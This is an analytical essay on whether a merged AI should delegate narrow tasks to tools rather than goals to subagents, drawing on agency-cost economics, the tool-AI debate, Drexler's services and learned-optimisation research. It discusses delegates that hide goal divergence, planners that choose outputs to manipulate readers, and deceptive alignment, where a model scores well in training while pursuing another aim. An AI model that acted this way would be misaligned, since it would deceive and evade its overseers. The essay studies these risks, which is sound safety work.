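# Delegating to tools instead of agents inside a merged AI

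## Why a merged AI would still have to delegate, and what that costs

A merged AI is a single AI that several AI agents form by combining their goals into one compromise goal. Merging would let agents with conflicting goals stop spending resources on the conflict. The merged AI must still delegate work to parts of itself, however, and a part with its own goals may come to pursue something other than the compromise. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on a delegate whose aims and knowledge differ from the principal's.

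One possible remedy is to give the parts narrow tasks and never goals. Each part would then be a tool, which performs a specified task within fixed limits and pursues no outcome beyond it, rather than a subagent, which receives a goal and chooses its own means over time. The engineer Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services describes a whole economy of tools, in which general capability comes from many task-performing services rather than from one agent. Whether a merged AI should want to work that way depends on what it loses by delegating goals, and some writers think it would lose nothing.

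### How two agents merge

Suppose agent A wants to build telescopes and agent B wants to restore coral reefs. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Call the two functions u_A and u_B. After the merger a single system maximises

U = w·u_A + (1 − w)·u_B

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that A's goal gets in the bargain.

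Say that A controls 60 units of resources and B controls 40, and that while they are separate each spends 10 on guarding against the other. That leaves 50 for telescopes and 30 for reefs. They then merge with w = 0.6. Nobody needs guarding against any more, so the merged system has all 100 units to divide. If each utility rises with the logarithm of the resources that go into the project, so that every extra unit adds less than the one before, then U is greatest where 0.6/x = 0.4/y, with x going to telescopes and y to reefs. The answer is 60 and 40, and both goals do better than before. (If the utilities rose in a straight line instead, the same formula would usually put everything into one project, so the agents have to bargain with the shape of their utilities in mind as well as the weight.)

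Real AIs may not represent their goals as formulas. Two AIs built from neural networks might instead merge by isolating the parts of their networks that encode their values and optimising a weighted average of the outputs. They would probably have to inspect each other's networks to agree on the weight. Nobody knows whether an advanced AI's values could be cleanly separated from the rest of its network. Even if most AIs' values are not separable, the few AIs whose values are might outcompete the others because they could merge.

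Even if the merger works, the system that maximises U is still spread over a lot of hardware, and possibly over a lot of space. Light takes between about 6 and 45 minutes to get to Mars and back, so a part on Mars must either wait for the centre or act on the information it already has. Even at short range, bandwidth is too limited for the centre to take in everything that every part observes. A system with a thousand problems to solve also has reason to work on them at once, and then a thousand processes will each know things the others don't.

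More computing power doesn't remove the need to delegate. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, with only the supply of chips limiting how much "AI Sundar" can oversee. This solves the problem that one human can only look at so much. But the extra chips run extra copies, each looking at a different product or customer, so AI Sundar is still delegating.

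The merged AI can choose whether to delegate a goal or a task. For a power station on Mars, "Keep the station supplied with power" is a goal, because it names a state of the world and leaves the means to the delegate. An example of a task is "Test these 400 panels, list the ones below 80% output, use at most two hours of computing and stop."

### What a principal loses by delegating

*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, gives the standard account of agency costs. It defines them as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring the delegate, the delegate's spending on bonding, and the residual loss. Bonding covers the delegate's guarantees that it won't act against the principal, such as submitting to audits. The residual loss is the value the principal still forgoes, despite monitoring and bonding, because the delegate's decisions differ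 from those that would serve the principal best.

Some invented figures for the Mars station illustrate these terms. A delegate that shared the merged AI's goal exactly would produce 100 units of value. An unwatched delegate with somewhat different priorities produces 60, for a residual loss of 40. If the merged AI spends 6 units on checking the delegate's decisions and the delegate spends 4 on keeping logs for inspection, output rises to 85 and the residual loss falls to 15. Agency costs are then 6 + 4 + 15 = 25, which leaves 75. Raising output to 95 might take another 20 units of checking and leave only 65, so the merged AI does better to accept the remaining 15 units of loss. Two firms would also haggle over who pays for the logs, whereas a merged AI and its delegate draw on the same resources.

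In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes what the agent gains from what the principal loses. An agent earns "agency rents" when the principal and rival agents can't see everything it knows and does. Agency failure can also occur without extra rents, when the principal gets less of what it wants. Since a subagent isn't paid a wage, Davidson and a co-author, in an essay on how far principal-agent economics applies to AI, suggest substituting computing power, so that the rent is the additional computing power an agent can use for its own purposes.

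Hanson lists conditions that make agency harder, including hidden information and actions, noisy outcomes, agents who are unique, and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. Uniqueness seems to be less of a problem with copies of one AI, since the principal can always start another. But being copies may also make it easier for them to coordinate.

He also points out that the economic literature has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things equal. That is some comfort, but Davidson and the co-author reply that in nearly all the models the principal knows every action open to the agent, and that hardly any have a principal less capable than the agent. The capability gap probably matters less inside a merged AI, where the whole should be at least as able as any part. But a part working on a new problem may well find an action the centre has never considered, which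 nearly all the models rule out.

### Divergence, error and the size of the plan

A delegate can fail its principal even when they share the same goals. If the Mars station loses power because a part misread a sensor, that part was pursuing the right goal but made a mistake. Better sensors will help, and the part has no reason to resist them. But a delegate whose goals have diverged from its principal's may have reason to hide evidence of the divergence. Taking goals away from the parts addresses divergence but doesn't prevent misread sensors.

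Faithful delegates can also do badly together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* gives the example of two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, minus 3 if both take the motorway or 2 if both take the beachfront. Even if these scores match what the passengers want, each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3 each. Their total is 6, when it would have been 8 if they had split up. Parts of a merged AI that all judged outcomes by the same U would favour splitting up, but they would still have to work out which of them takes the beachfront.

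Explaining the overall plan to each part of a merged AI also takes effort. Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) would remove much of what stops firms from growing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that his problem in large companies had been that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that his aims differed from his employer's. Even perfectly aligned workers might have this problem, because communicating the full plan to everyone takes a lot of effort.

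Dai answered that a firm of aligned workers could split into divisions that run almost as separate companies, under a chief executive who steps in only for the rare gains from coordinating them. Few people would then need to know the whole plan. Shah came to think that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than coordination problems among workers with the same values. Dai kept some doubt, partly because Hanson had remarked that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. So even a merged AI whose parts all shared the same values would still need some resources to coordinate them, and it would also have to give its tools instructions.

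### Whether one AI has agency costs at all

In a passage that a reader later quoted under Dai's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a reason to expect only small losses from divergent preferences within an AI. Bostrom wrote that bureaucracy and agency problems limit the growth of human organisations, but that an AI might avoid some of these problems because its modules "need not have individual preferences that diverge" from those of the whole. It would also be better at keeping secrets, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

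"Need not" is a claim about what a designer could achieve. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) describes a stronger and common presumption, that a singleton would become arbitrarily stable and arbitrarily good at correcting its own errors. A singleton is a single agent with no rival in its domain, and one might form when many agents assemble into one.

Dai's explanation is that much of the waste between people comes from private information they have reason to misreport. If a monopolist knew what each buyer would pay, it could charge each one a penny less than that, and every worthwhile sale would go through. But buyers won't tell, since an honest answer raises the price, so the monopolist sets a price that drives some of them away. Copies of a single AI have the same values, or at least much closer ones than different humans do. None of them gains by misleading another, so they can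 just ask each other for honest reports. In the Mars example, most of the 6 units of monitoring would be unnecessary.

Dwarkesh draws the same conclusion for firms made of copies, where every employee optimises only for the company's bottom line. He gives his overall picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also expects a worse agency problem between the AI that runs the firm and its outside shareholders, who would know next to nothing by comparison.

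The argument from copies seems right at the moment of copying, but it is less clear afterwards, because copies are useful to the extent that they do different things. Dai thought that each copy could specialise and "probably still" keep its values in line with the whole. In *The Singularity as Cognitive Decoupling*, Beren (2023) instead expects the copies of a self-replicating AI to adapt to different niches and begin to diverge, much as species do. Neither offers evidence from an actual system. Honest reporting doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on the shared values in question.

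### The read-only node

Users of LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in AI, discussed this question around 2010 in a thread called the Irrationality Game. They posted beliefs they expected others to reject, and voted up whatever they disagreed with. One user, mattnewport, put 90% on the claim that a singleton AI is not a stable equilibrium and so is highly unlikely to dominate the future (archived in *All of mattnewport's Comments + Replies*). Another, wedrifid, disagreed so strongly that he wanted to vote this up a dozen times, because a singleton was the most stable equilibrium he could conceive of.

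The reasoning behind the 90% started from the speed of light. To dominate a large region, an AI needs sub-agents at a distance, each with a sub-goal. Strict control restricts their design and makes them worse at their jobs, while looser control lets them act against the higher goal. Armies face the same choice, and units with some authority to decide in the field generally fight better than units that must wait for orders. mattnewport didn't think a singleton could escape the principal-agent problem.

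A user called orthonormal answered that ant colonies don't generally have this problem, and that humans have it mostly because evolution selected each of us as a separate, selfish replicator. The reply was that worker bees show nepotism when they choose which larvae to raise as queens, that ants from different colonies commonly attack each other, and that large human organisations, the most complex cases of coordination we know, have far more internal conflict than insect colonies do. orthonormal objected that fights between colonies were irrelevant because the comparison was with a single colony.

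Another comment compared large AIs to animal bodies, suggesting that they might suffer from something like cancer or autoimmune disease. This is a better analogy than the ants, because the cells of a body are very nearly copies of one another, and a few of them still harm the rest. The defenders reasonably replied that an engineered genome could do better than an evolved one, and that people already write software that copies itself with so few errors that they never expect to see one. Evolution has not made copying perfect partly because a genome that never mutates can't adapt when its niche changes. Tamsin Leake has since gone further in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that a well-designed AI could carry enough error-correcting code to keep its instances almost entirely uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe.

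The rejoinder in the thread, which seems to be the central objection, was that a sub-agent has to adjust itself to unexpected conditions, so faithful copying can't be enough. Error-correcting code protects a part against accidental changes to what it has stored, but a part that learns is meant to change, and the code can't distinguish a useful lesson from the start of a drift. A merged AI might have one advantage here. If its founders could isolate their values well enough to average them, it can perhaps lock those values in each part and let only the rest learn. Even then, which actions serve a locked goal depends on concepts that keep changing as the part learns.

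Both sides then narrowed the claim. One commenter understood the sceptics to mean that a singleton could in principle stay a singleton, but only by giving up a lot of adaptability and efficiency. The same commenter added that it might accept that loss if the alternative was a race among competitors to use up the resources of space.

The sceptical reply was that the AI would have to give up all adaptability. It would send out only nodes whose instructions were all in read-only memory, which a machine can read but not rewrite. Each node would periodically wipe its other memory, keep three copies of its instructions, and destroy itself if it found a fault in any copy. A very strong directive would forbid anything that let a node store information long term. Somebody fairly pointed out that failing to imagine a better design is only weak evidence that none exists, but the thread made little progress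 after that.

The read-only node is an early and rather extreme statement of the tool-only restriction, the rule that a merged AI delegates tasks to tools and never goals to subagents. The thread's proposal removes only the node's ability to change, so a node with frozen instructions could still have a goal and pursue it for a million years without drifting. The tool-only restriction removes the goal, but may leave a tool some room to remember and learn. In both cases, the merged AI protects its unity by using delegates that can do less.

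It is hard to say how much less without a more precise definition of a tool. A program that tests solar panels is clearly a tool, but a thousand such programs running the Mars station together might have a goal that nobody assigned. In some economic models, the principal pays no wage and only limits what the agent may do. As Davidson and the co-author note, those models assume that the limits hold, which is a large part of what needs to be shown for a merged AI. Even if the limits hold, the merged AI gives up abilities that it can't break down into tasks, and it loses time whenever a tool meets something its instructions don't cover and the centre is twenty light-minutes away. At some point these losses outweigh the 25 units of agency costs that come with a subagent. A merged AI with rivals may also be forced to use subagents. Dai, for example, expected systems of separate services to lose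 out to a unified agent.

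## What counts as a tool, and how work is divided among tools

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would have to be an agent, when it could be a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore.

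*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces in full a passage in which Karnofsky compares a tool's instructions with an agent's. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions score well, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the step after it in most or all modern software, so they could always choose to write the tool's version of that step.

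Suppose a merged AI needs nickel for its telescopes, decides to build a refinery on a metal-rich asteroid, and uses a program to work out where the furnace should go. A tool in Karnofsky's sense would return a ranked list of sites with the reasons for each score, while an agent would choose a site and send out the drills itself.

The tool might still rank the wrong site first because it misread the question. Karnofsky argued that it would have no reason to trick anyone into choosing that site, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. It would also take D as fixed rather than gather more data itself. If more drilling would improve the ranking, it would explain why and suggest where to drill. Once its users had seen that its suggestions worked, they could let it skip some of these reviews.

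### Whether an unexecuted plan is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that a powerful planner can be dangerous even if it only shows people plans. The instruction "Describe the consequences to the user" leaves out the criterion a program needs for choosing one description over another. If the criterion is how closely the user's beliefs will match reality after reading the description, the program is choosing text for its effect on a person. A commenter called Viliam_Bur had imagined a patient who asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that he will die soon whatever anyone does. It gives that answer, and the patient's suicide makes it true and ends the disease at no cost.

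Reading the plan before carrying it out may not help much. The true explanation for a pawn move by the chess program Deep Blue is a search tree with billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, no human can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. A comment under the repost of Karnofsky's objection makes the same point with a joke in which a program reports its best plan for peace on earth, somebody presses Enter, and two years later no people are left.

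Yudkowsky also doubted that a strong planner would work much like Google Maps. Google Maps can't check every route, so it relies on shortcuts, and for harder problems somebody has to invent the shortcuts. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and about another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that could beat that result would have to do original research and write its own programs. Yudkowsky didn't rule out that such a planner might be the best design, but he thought that making it safe would take nearly the same skills as making an agent safe.

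Both men had a human reader in mind, and the argument changes if the reader is the centre of a merged AI. The centre can read a search tree with billions of positions, but doing so may not be worthwhile, because if checking a plan takes as much computing as making it, there was little point in delegating. Some results take little computing to check (one pass through a sorted list shows whether it is in order), but to check a furnace site the centre would have to model the ground again.

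Text that a program selects for its effect remains a problem even with a better reader. Another commenter under the repost noticed that the planner's prediction step could predict either what would happen if the user carried out action A or what would happen if the program output A. Only a planner that predicts the effects of its output takes the reader's reaction into account when it chooses what to report. Karnofsky's distinction concerns the step after the calculation, so it doesn't settle which of these the planner predicts. A merged AI would want its planners to predict what would happen if the user carried out the action.

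Karnofsky's distinction also depends on a person who reads the output and decides whether to act on it. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without such a decision. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix automatically. Karnofsky's wording makes both programs agents because they execute what they calculate, though neither seems like a threat. Inside a merged AI, the more likely mistake is to classify part of an agent as a tool. If the centre forwards every top-ranked plan straight to the drills, the planner, the centre and the drills together do what Karnofsky's agent does, even though the planner only displays plans.

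### Tests that ignore who presses the button

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for acting) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm does count, since it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

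Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it aims right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it aims left, with probability 0.30. Now swap the odds for the cheese. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has learned about the swap will aim left. Or leave the cheese where it was and make the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that has learned this will aim away from the cheese in order to slide into it.

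The method can also show what the mouse is after. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the slipperiness of the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. This may be the more useful half of the method for a merged AI. It could cut the connection between a tool's output and some larger outcome, and see whether the tool's behaviour had depended on that connection.

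A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way, since the trained policy is frozen and only retraining would change it.

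The read-only node from the LessWrong thread isn't an agent by this definition if its memory holds a fixed table of responses. But if its memory holds a planner that consults an updatable map, the node would adapt to new consequences without any change to its code.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask instead which description of a system explains its behaviour better. A "device" description states directly what output follows from each input. An "agent" description states what the system is trying to optimise and works out the behaviour from that. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

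P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. If the agent descriptions gave the behaviour a probability of 1 in 10 and the device descriptions gave it 1 in 1,000, the answer would be about 0.99. In one version each extra bit in a description halves its weight, so a short explanation beats a long one that fits equally well.

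In the test world, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device needs a rule for each of 24 combinations of its last move and what is in front of it, and there are more than 10^14 ways to fill in those rules. An agent needs only one of four goals, such as reaching the red balloon.

Orseau and colleagues call the thermostat a knife-edge case, because the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as short as the goal description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The network that proposes moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo can play at a high level by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a system can be easier to describe in terms of goals even if it does no planning while it runs.

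### A sorting routine, a route planner and a refinery keeper

The first of three delegates the refinery might use is a routine that sorts drill samples by nickel content. If the centre started throwing away the top-ranked samples instead of mining where they came from, the routine would return the same list as before, so it isn't an agent on the definition in *Discovering Agents*. The device-or-agent comparison helps less here because "put the list in order" is about as short when stated as a rule as when stated as a goal. Kenton and colleagues criticise the comparison for this, since the description of a very simple behaviour is too short to compress. They also object that it only considers what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. Their own test avoids this, but it requires somebody who can run the experiments.

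The second delegate plans routes for the machines that haul ore from the mine to the furnace. Karnofsky would call it a tool, because it only displays routes. Orseau and colleagues' method probably favours classifying it as an agent, because "take the fastest route" is a much shorter description than a table of routes between every pair of points. The mouse test gives a mixed result. If a tunnel collapses and the map updates, the planner changes its routes, so it responds to a change in what hauling along that tunnel would achieve. But it adapts only to changes in the map. If the haulers began turning left wherever the route goes right, the planner would keep producing the same routes until somebody reprogrammed it.

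The third is a system instructed to keep the refinery running by whatever means it chooses. If a pump fails, the system switches to a spare. When the spares run out, it makes new ones or takes them from another machine. If the centre's own orders start to interrupt production, the system has a reason to adapt to those too. It is an agent on both tests, and would be even without access to the controls. If it could only submit requests for the centre to approve, it would still have reason to choose the ones the centre was likely to approve.

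A box with fifty rules such as "if pump 1 stops, start pump 2" might do the same job as a subagent for a year or two and look identical from outside. But if someone rewired pump 2 to run backwards, the box would keep starting it. The merged AI therefore can't tell a tool from a subagent by its job description.

These three cases suggest that the difference between a tool and an agent is a matter of degree. It depends on how many changes in the consequences of a delegate's output would lead the delegate to alter that output. No such change would alter the sorting routine's output, while the route planner would respond to changes in travel time and the refinery keeper to any change that affects production.

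*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea of degrees of agency to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely response to the surroundings, and initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. A system can meet some requirements of even the weak notion without meeting them all, as when a furnace controller is autonomous and responds quickly but takes no initiative.

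A merged AI could still set a sharp rule for what counts as a tool, even though the difference between tools and agents is gradual. Each task would come with a list of the facts the tool may respond to, the actions it may take and when it stops. The route planner would qualify as a tool because it may respond only to travel time. But the rule depends on the quality of the list, and more useful tools tend to have longer lists.

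### Drexler's services

A route planner can't build a refinery by itself, and the larger question is whether many tools together could. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that they could do anything a superintelligent agent could. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. His comprehensive AI services are systems that each perform a bounded task with limited resources and time.

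Developing new services is also one of the tasks. If the refinery needs a program to control welding in very low gravity, the merged AI sends a specification and some test cases to a development service, which returns a welding program and its test results. The merged AI doesn't need a general engineer who learns to weld. The welding program can improve from one version to the next without taking part in its own improvement. Karnofsky suggested something similar in 2012, a self-improvement process that ends after a set number of rounds and yields a new tool.

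Large decisions go through several services. Planners propose competing plans, separate critics evaluate them, and a decision-maker selects one. Suppose the plans are for producing nickel on an asteroid. One planner proposes a furnace heated by sunlight and predicts 1,000 tonnes a year, while another proposes an electric furnace and predicts 900. A critic that hasn't seen either prediction finds that the asteroid's rotation leaves the first site dark for much of the time, and estimates that it would produce 600 tonnes a year. Its estimate for the electric furnace is 900, so the decision-maker picks that one.

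The plan loses whether the first planner made a mistake or inflated its figure, so the critic doesn't need to establish which. But the critic must work differently from the planner, because if both relied on the same faulty model of the asteroid's rotation, the critic would confirm the planner's figure of 1,000 tonnes.

By early 2023 Drexler had restated the idea for large language models, which generate varied outputs in response to prompts. He called the result an "open agency", and contrasted it with a single opaque agent that keeps its goals and plans inside itself. In an open agency the goal is part of a prompt. Generative models turn it into many plans, most of which nobody uses, and a range of critics help to choose among the rest. The plans have to exist outside the models in a form that other components can act on, and Drexler suggests rejecting the ones that come with poor explanations.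 (Yudkowsky's worry applies here, since a rule that favours good explanations may also favour persuasive ones.)

The roles can be divided even when the systems filling them are very capable. Drexler stresses that the architecture describes roles and relationships, and that one such model could fill any or all of the roles. A refinery's planner and critic might be two runs of the same model with different prompts, although they would then be more likely to share a blind spot.

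Drexler thinks a single agent may work well for driving a car or playing a board game, which require fast decisions. He expects open agencies to suit jobs that coordinate many skills over time, such as building a factory, which is close to what the merged AI is doing on the asteroid. He argues that combining planning, management, execution and auditing in one process would have serious drawbacks in these jobs, and that "any gains in simplicity would be illusory". This seems plausible for human organisations, which have good reasons to separate these roles, but he offers no measurements for AI systems.

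An open agency also allows more than the tool-only restriction does. The systems that carry out its plans are "task-oriented agents" with schedules and budgets. One might be told to "have a working furnace at site 4 within 90 days, using at most these materials". Even with those limits, this is a goal, so the system that receives it is a subagent. Under the tool-only restriction, the merged AI would have to divide the job further, into separate tasks for the walls, anchors and welds.

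### Where the goal is held

*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* names four parts of agency, which makes it easier to think about how to divide a job. Goals are what a system is trying to achieve, and implementation capacity is its ability to act. Situational awareness is its understanding of the facts that matter to the goal, and planning capacity is its ability to choose actions that serve the goal. A person who wants a cup of tea has all four, but they can also come from different systems.

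Someone who consults a coach keeps the goal and the knowledge of the situation and gets only planning from the coach. A patient who goes to a doctor for tests and a home treatment gets an understanding of the problem and a plan, then carries out the plan. Someone who hires a web designer gets implementation and some planning, because the designer works out how to handle obstacles without knowing every reason for the job. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies the understanding, planning and implementation, but not the goal.

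The important claim for a merged AI is that a system could provide useful plans for someone else's goal without having any goals of its own. Similarly, a homeowner can work out how a burglar would break into the house without wanting to burgle it. So when the centre sends a planner the target of 900 tonnes a year, the target is one of the inputs to a calculation. The planner's work ends when it returns a plan, and it has no goal that depends on whether anything is mined.

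It may be hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goal-directed tendency, and divergence could return that way. One author later commented that the post raises many more questions than it answers, and that a year of further thought had not produced many good answers. Nobody has yet shown that all four parts can be cleanly separated in a very capable system. It seems clear that the parts need something to connect them, which the post calls scaffolding. The post suggests that a lack of good scaffolding could be what limits such systems.

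### Building the refinery

In the refinery, the centre of the merged AI holds the goal of getting enough nickel for the telescopes without taking more from the reefs than the founders' compromise allows. No tool receives that goal. The main tasks might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Task | What the tool receives | What it returns | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40 drill sites, a maximum depth and an energy budget | Nickel content at each site, with a margin of error | After the last site, or when the energy runs out |
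| Planning | The survey, a parts list, a target output and a budget | One plan, with its predicted output, cost and assumptions | On returning a plan, or after two hours of computing |
| Criticism | A plan without its predictions | A list of faults and a separate estimate | After the last step of the plan |
| Developing a welding program | A specification and test cases | A program and its test results | When a program passes, or after 100 attempts |
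| Construction | A drawing of one furnace wall, the parts and limits on force | The wall and a record of each weld | When the wall is complete, or at any reading outside the limits |
| Inspection | The same drawing and access to the wall | Measurements and differences from the drawing | After the last measuring point |
| Operation | Temperature settings and a rule to cut the power above a set limit | A log of temperatures and metal produced | After 24 hours |

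The last row replaces the refinery keeper with a tool that runs the furnace for a day and stops. No tool has the job of keeping the refinery running, which continues because the centre issues the same task again each morning. If the centre no longer wants nickel, it doesn't reissue the task, the furnace goes cold, and nothing on the asteroid has a reason to object.

The rule to cut the power above a certain temperature is a fixed local rule, an instruction set in advance that lets a tool respond to what it observes without choosing new aims. Fixed local rules can deal with anything the centre foresaw. An example is the easiest way to see what happens when the centre didn't foresee something.

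Suppose a construction drill is sinking an anchor for the furnace wall and breaks into ice where the survey had reported rock. When the resistance drops below the limit in its task, the drill follows a fixed local rule to withdraw and seal the hole, then stops and returns its readings. The centre works out which other tasks relied on solid ground there, orders a new survey, waits for the result, and sends it to the planners. When the revised plans arrive, the centre sends them to the critics, waits for their replies, picks a plan, and issues a new construction task. Counting the drill's report, that makes eight messages to and from the centre. A subagent with the goal of building a working furnace could have moved the wall thirty metres and reported the change afterwards.

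The ice might also be useful, because the merged AI could split the water into hydrogen and oxygen and use them as rocket fuel. But the planners' task is to find a place for the furnace, so they will treat the ice as an obstacle and route around it. Only the centre has the goal, so only it can consider whether the ice is worth more than the nickel. It could add "report anything valuable" to every task, but a tool can't judge what is valuable without knowing a lot about what the merged AI wants.

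### Why the work collects at the centre

With 200 tasks, each affecting three others, the centre has 600 connections to keep consistent. If one task in twenty ends in a surprise, and each surprise makes the centre revise and reissue 20 tasks, the ten surprises raise the number of tasks it issues from 200 to 400. These figures are again invented, but the work does grow with both the number of tasks and the rate of surprises, and splitting a job into narrower tasks tends to increase both. A narrower task leaves the tool less room to deal with something unexpected before it has to stop.

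More tools can do some of this work. A scheduling tool could receive all 600 connections and return a list of conflicts, and a monitoring tool could sort incoming reports by urgency. Tools can find a conflict, but settling it usually requires a tradeoff, and the right tradeoff depends on the goal.

The centre could send out prices instead. Suppose it tells the planners that a tonne of nickel is worth 5 units and each day of delay costs 3. Moving the furnace away from the ice takes 14 days, which costs 42 units. Leaving it in place would lose 12 tonnes of nickel, worth 60, so a planner can recommend the move without asking the centre. Such prices let a tool make trade-offs that serve a goal it doesn't have. They work for small changes from the conditions in which the centre set them. If a telescope has to launch on a fixed date, the fourteenth day of delay may cost far more than the first,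 and the centre has to notice this and change the price.

Human firms deal with the same pressure by delegating goals, as in Dai's firm of nearly independent divisions. The tool-only restriction rules this out because a division head is a subagent, so the chief executive would have to make every decision that division heads make now.

The centre of a merged AI could handle much more of this than a human executive, and it could run copies of itself to share the load, one for the mine and another for the furnace. But each copy would need the goal in order to make choices for its half of the refinery, which would make it a subagent. To keep the restriction, the merged AI has to route all of those choices through a single process, and the tools on the asteroid have to wait for its decisions.

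## How goal divergence could return through the tools

A merged AI that routes every choice through one process is trying to keep its parts from having their own goals. A part might still acquire an unintended goal through training, or because a plan called for a subagent. Several tools might behave like an agent when connected. A tool without a goal might also optimize for a score that differs from the merged AI's goals.

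### Optimisers that training produces

Most of the refinery's tools would probably be neural networks, which nobody programs line by line. A training algorithm adjusts the network until it scores well, and whoever runs the training sees the scores but not the method behind them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that the method might be a search. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching, although the person who designed it was one. A learned optimiser is a trained network that searches in this way, and its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

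Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, the objective "reach something red" earns the same score as "reach a door", so the scores can't favour one over the other. If the agent has learned to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it will navigate skilfully to the red objects. More skill would only get it to the wrong place sooner.

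It isn't obvious why training would produce a search when it could produce a set of good fixed responses. Hubinger and colleagues answer with a simple model. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuning fixed responses, which have to cover N different situations, or on building a network that does x bits of search for itself in whatever situation it meets. If building that ability costs f(x) bits, the total optimisation applied to each situation is

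(P − f(x))/N + x

and training favours the x that makes this largest. Suppose f(x) = 50x. Each bit of search then adds 1 to the total and takes away 50/N. For a welding program that only ever meets 10 kinds of joint, a bit of search costs 5 bits of tuning on every joint, so training would leave search out. For a construction robot that meets 1,000 kinds of obstacle it costs 0.05, and training would put in as much search as it could.

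The tool-only restriction helps here, because a narrow task has a small N. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that many separate AI services, each with a highly restricted task, might match a general system while being less likely to contain learned optimisers.

Other factors matter besides N. Training also tends to favour compact solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than the list of turns for one long maze. So a tool trained on a single maze might still contain a search that could solve any maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalising running time discourages learned search, while stored memory encourages it. This suggests that a merged AI should prefer tools that answer quickly and keep no memory afterwards, though such tools would do worse on hard problems. Hubinger and colleagues also expect more trouble from tasks that involve predicting people, since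 the machinery for working out how somebody else plans can also be used to plan. A merged AI would have the same problem with any tool that predicts what its rivals will do.

Even a tool that contains a search may be harmless. The refinery's route planner searches through routes, but its objective concerns only lines on a map. The danger comes from a tool whose objective concerns the world outside its task. In the worst version, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the network models the training objective and scores well on it as a means to some other end. The merged AI would then learn very little about the tool's objective from good test results.

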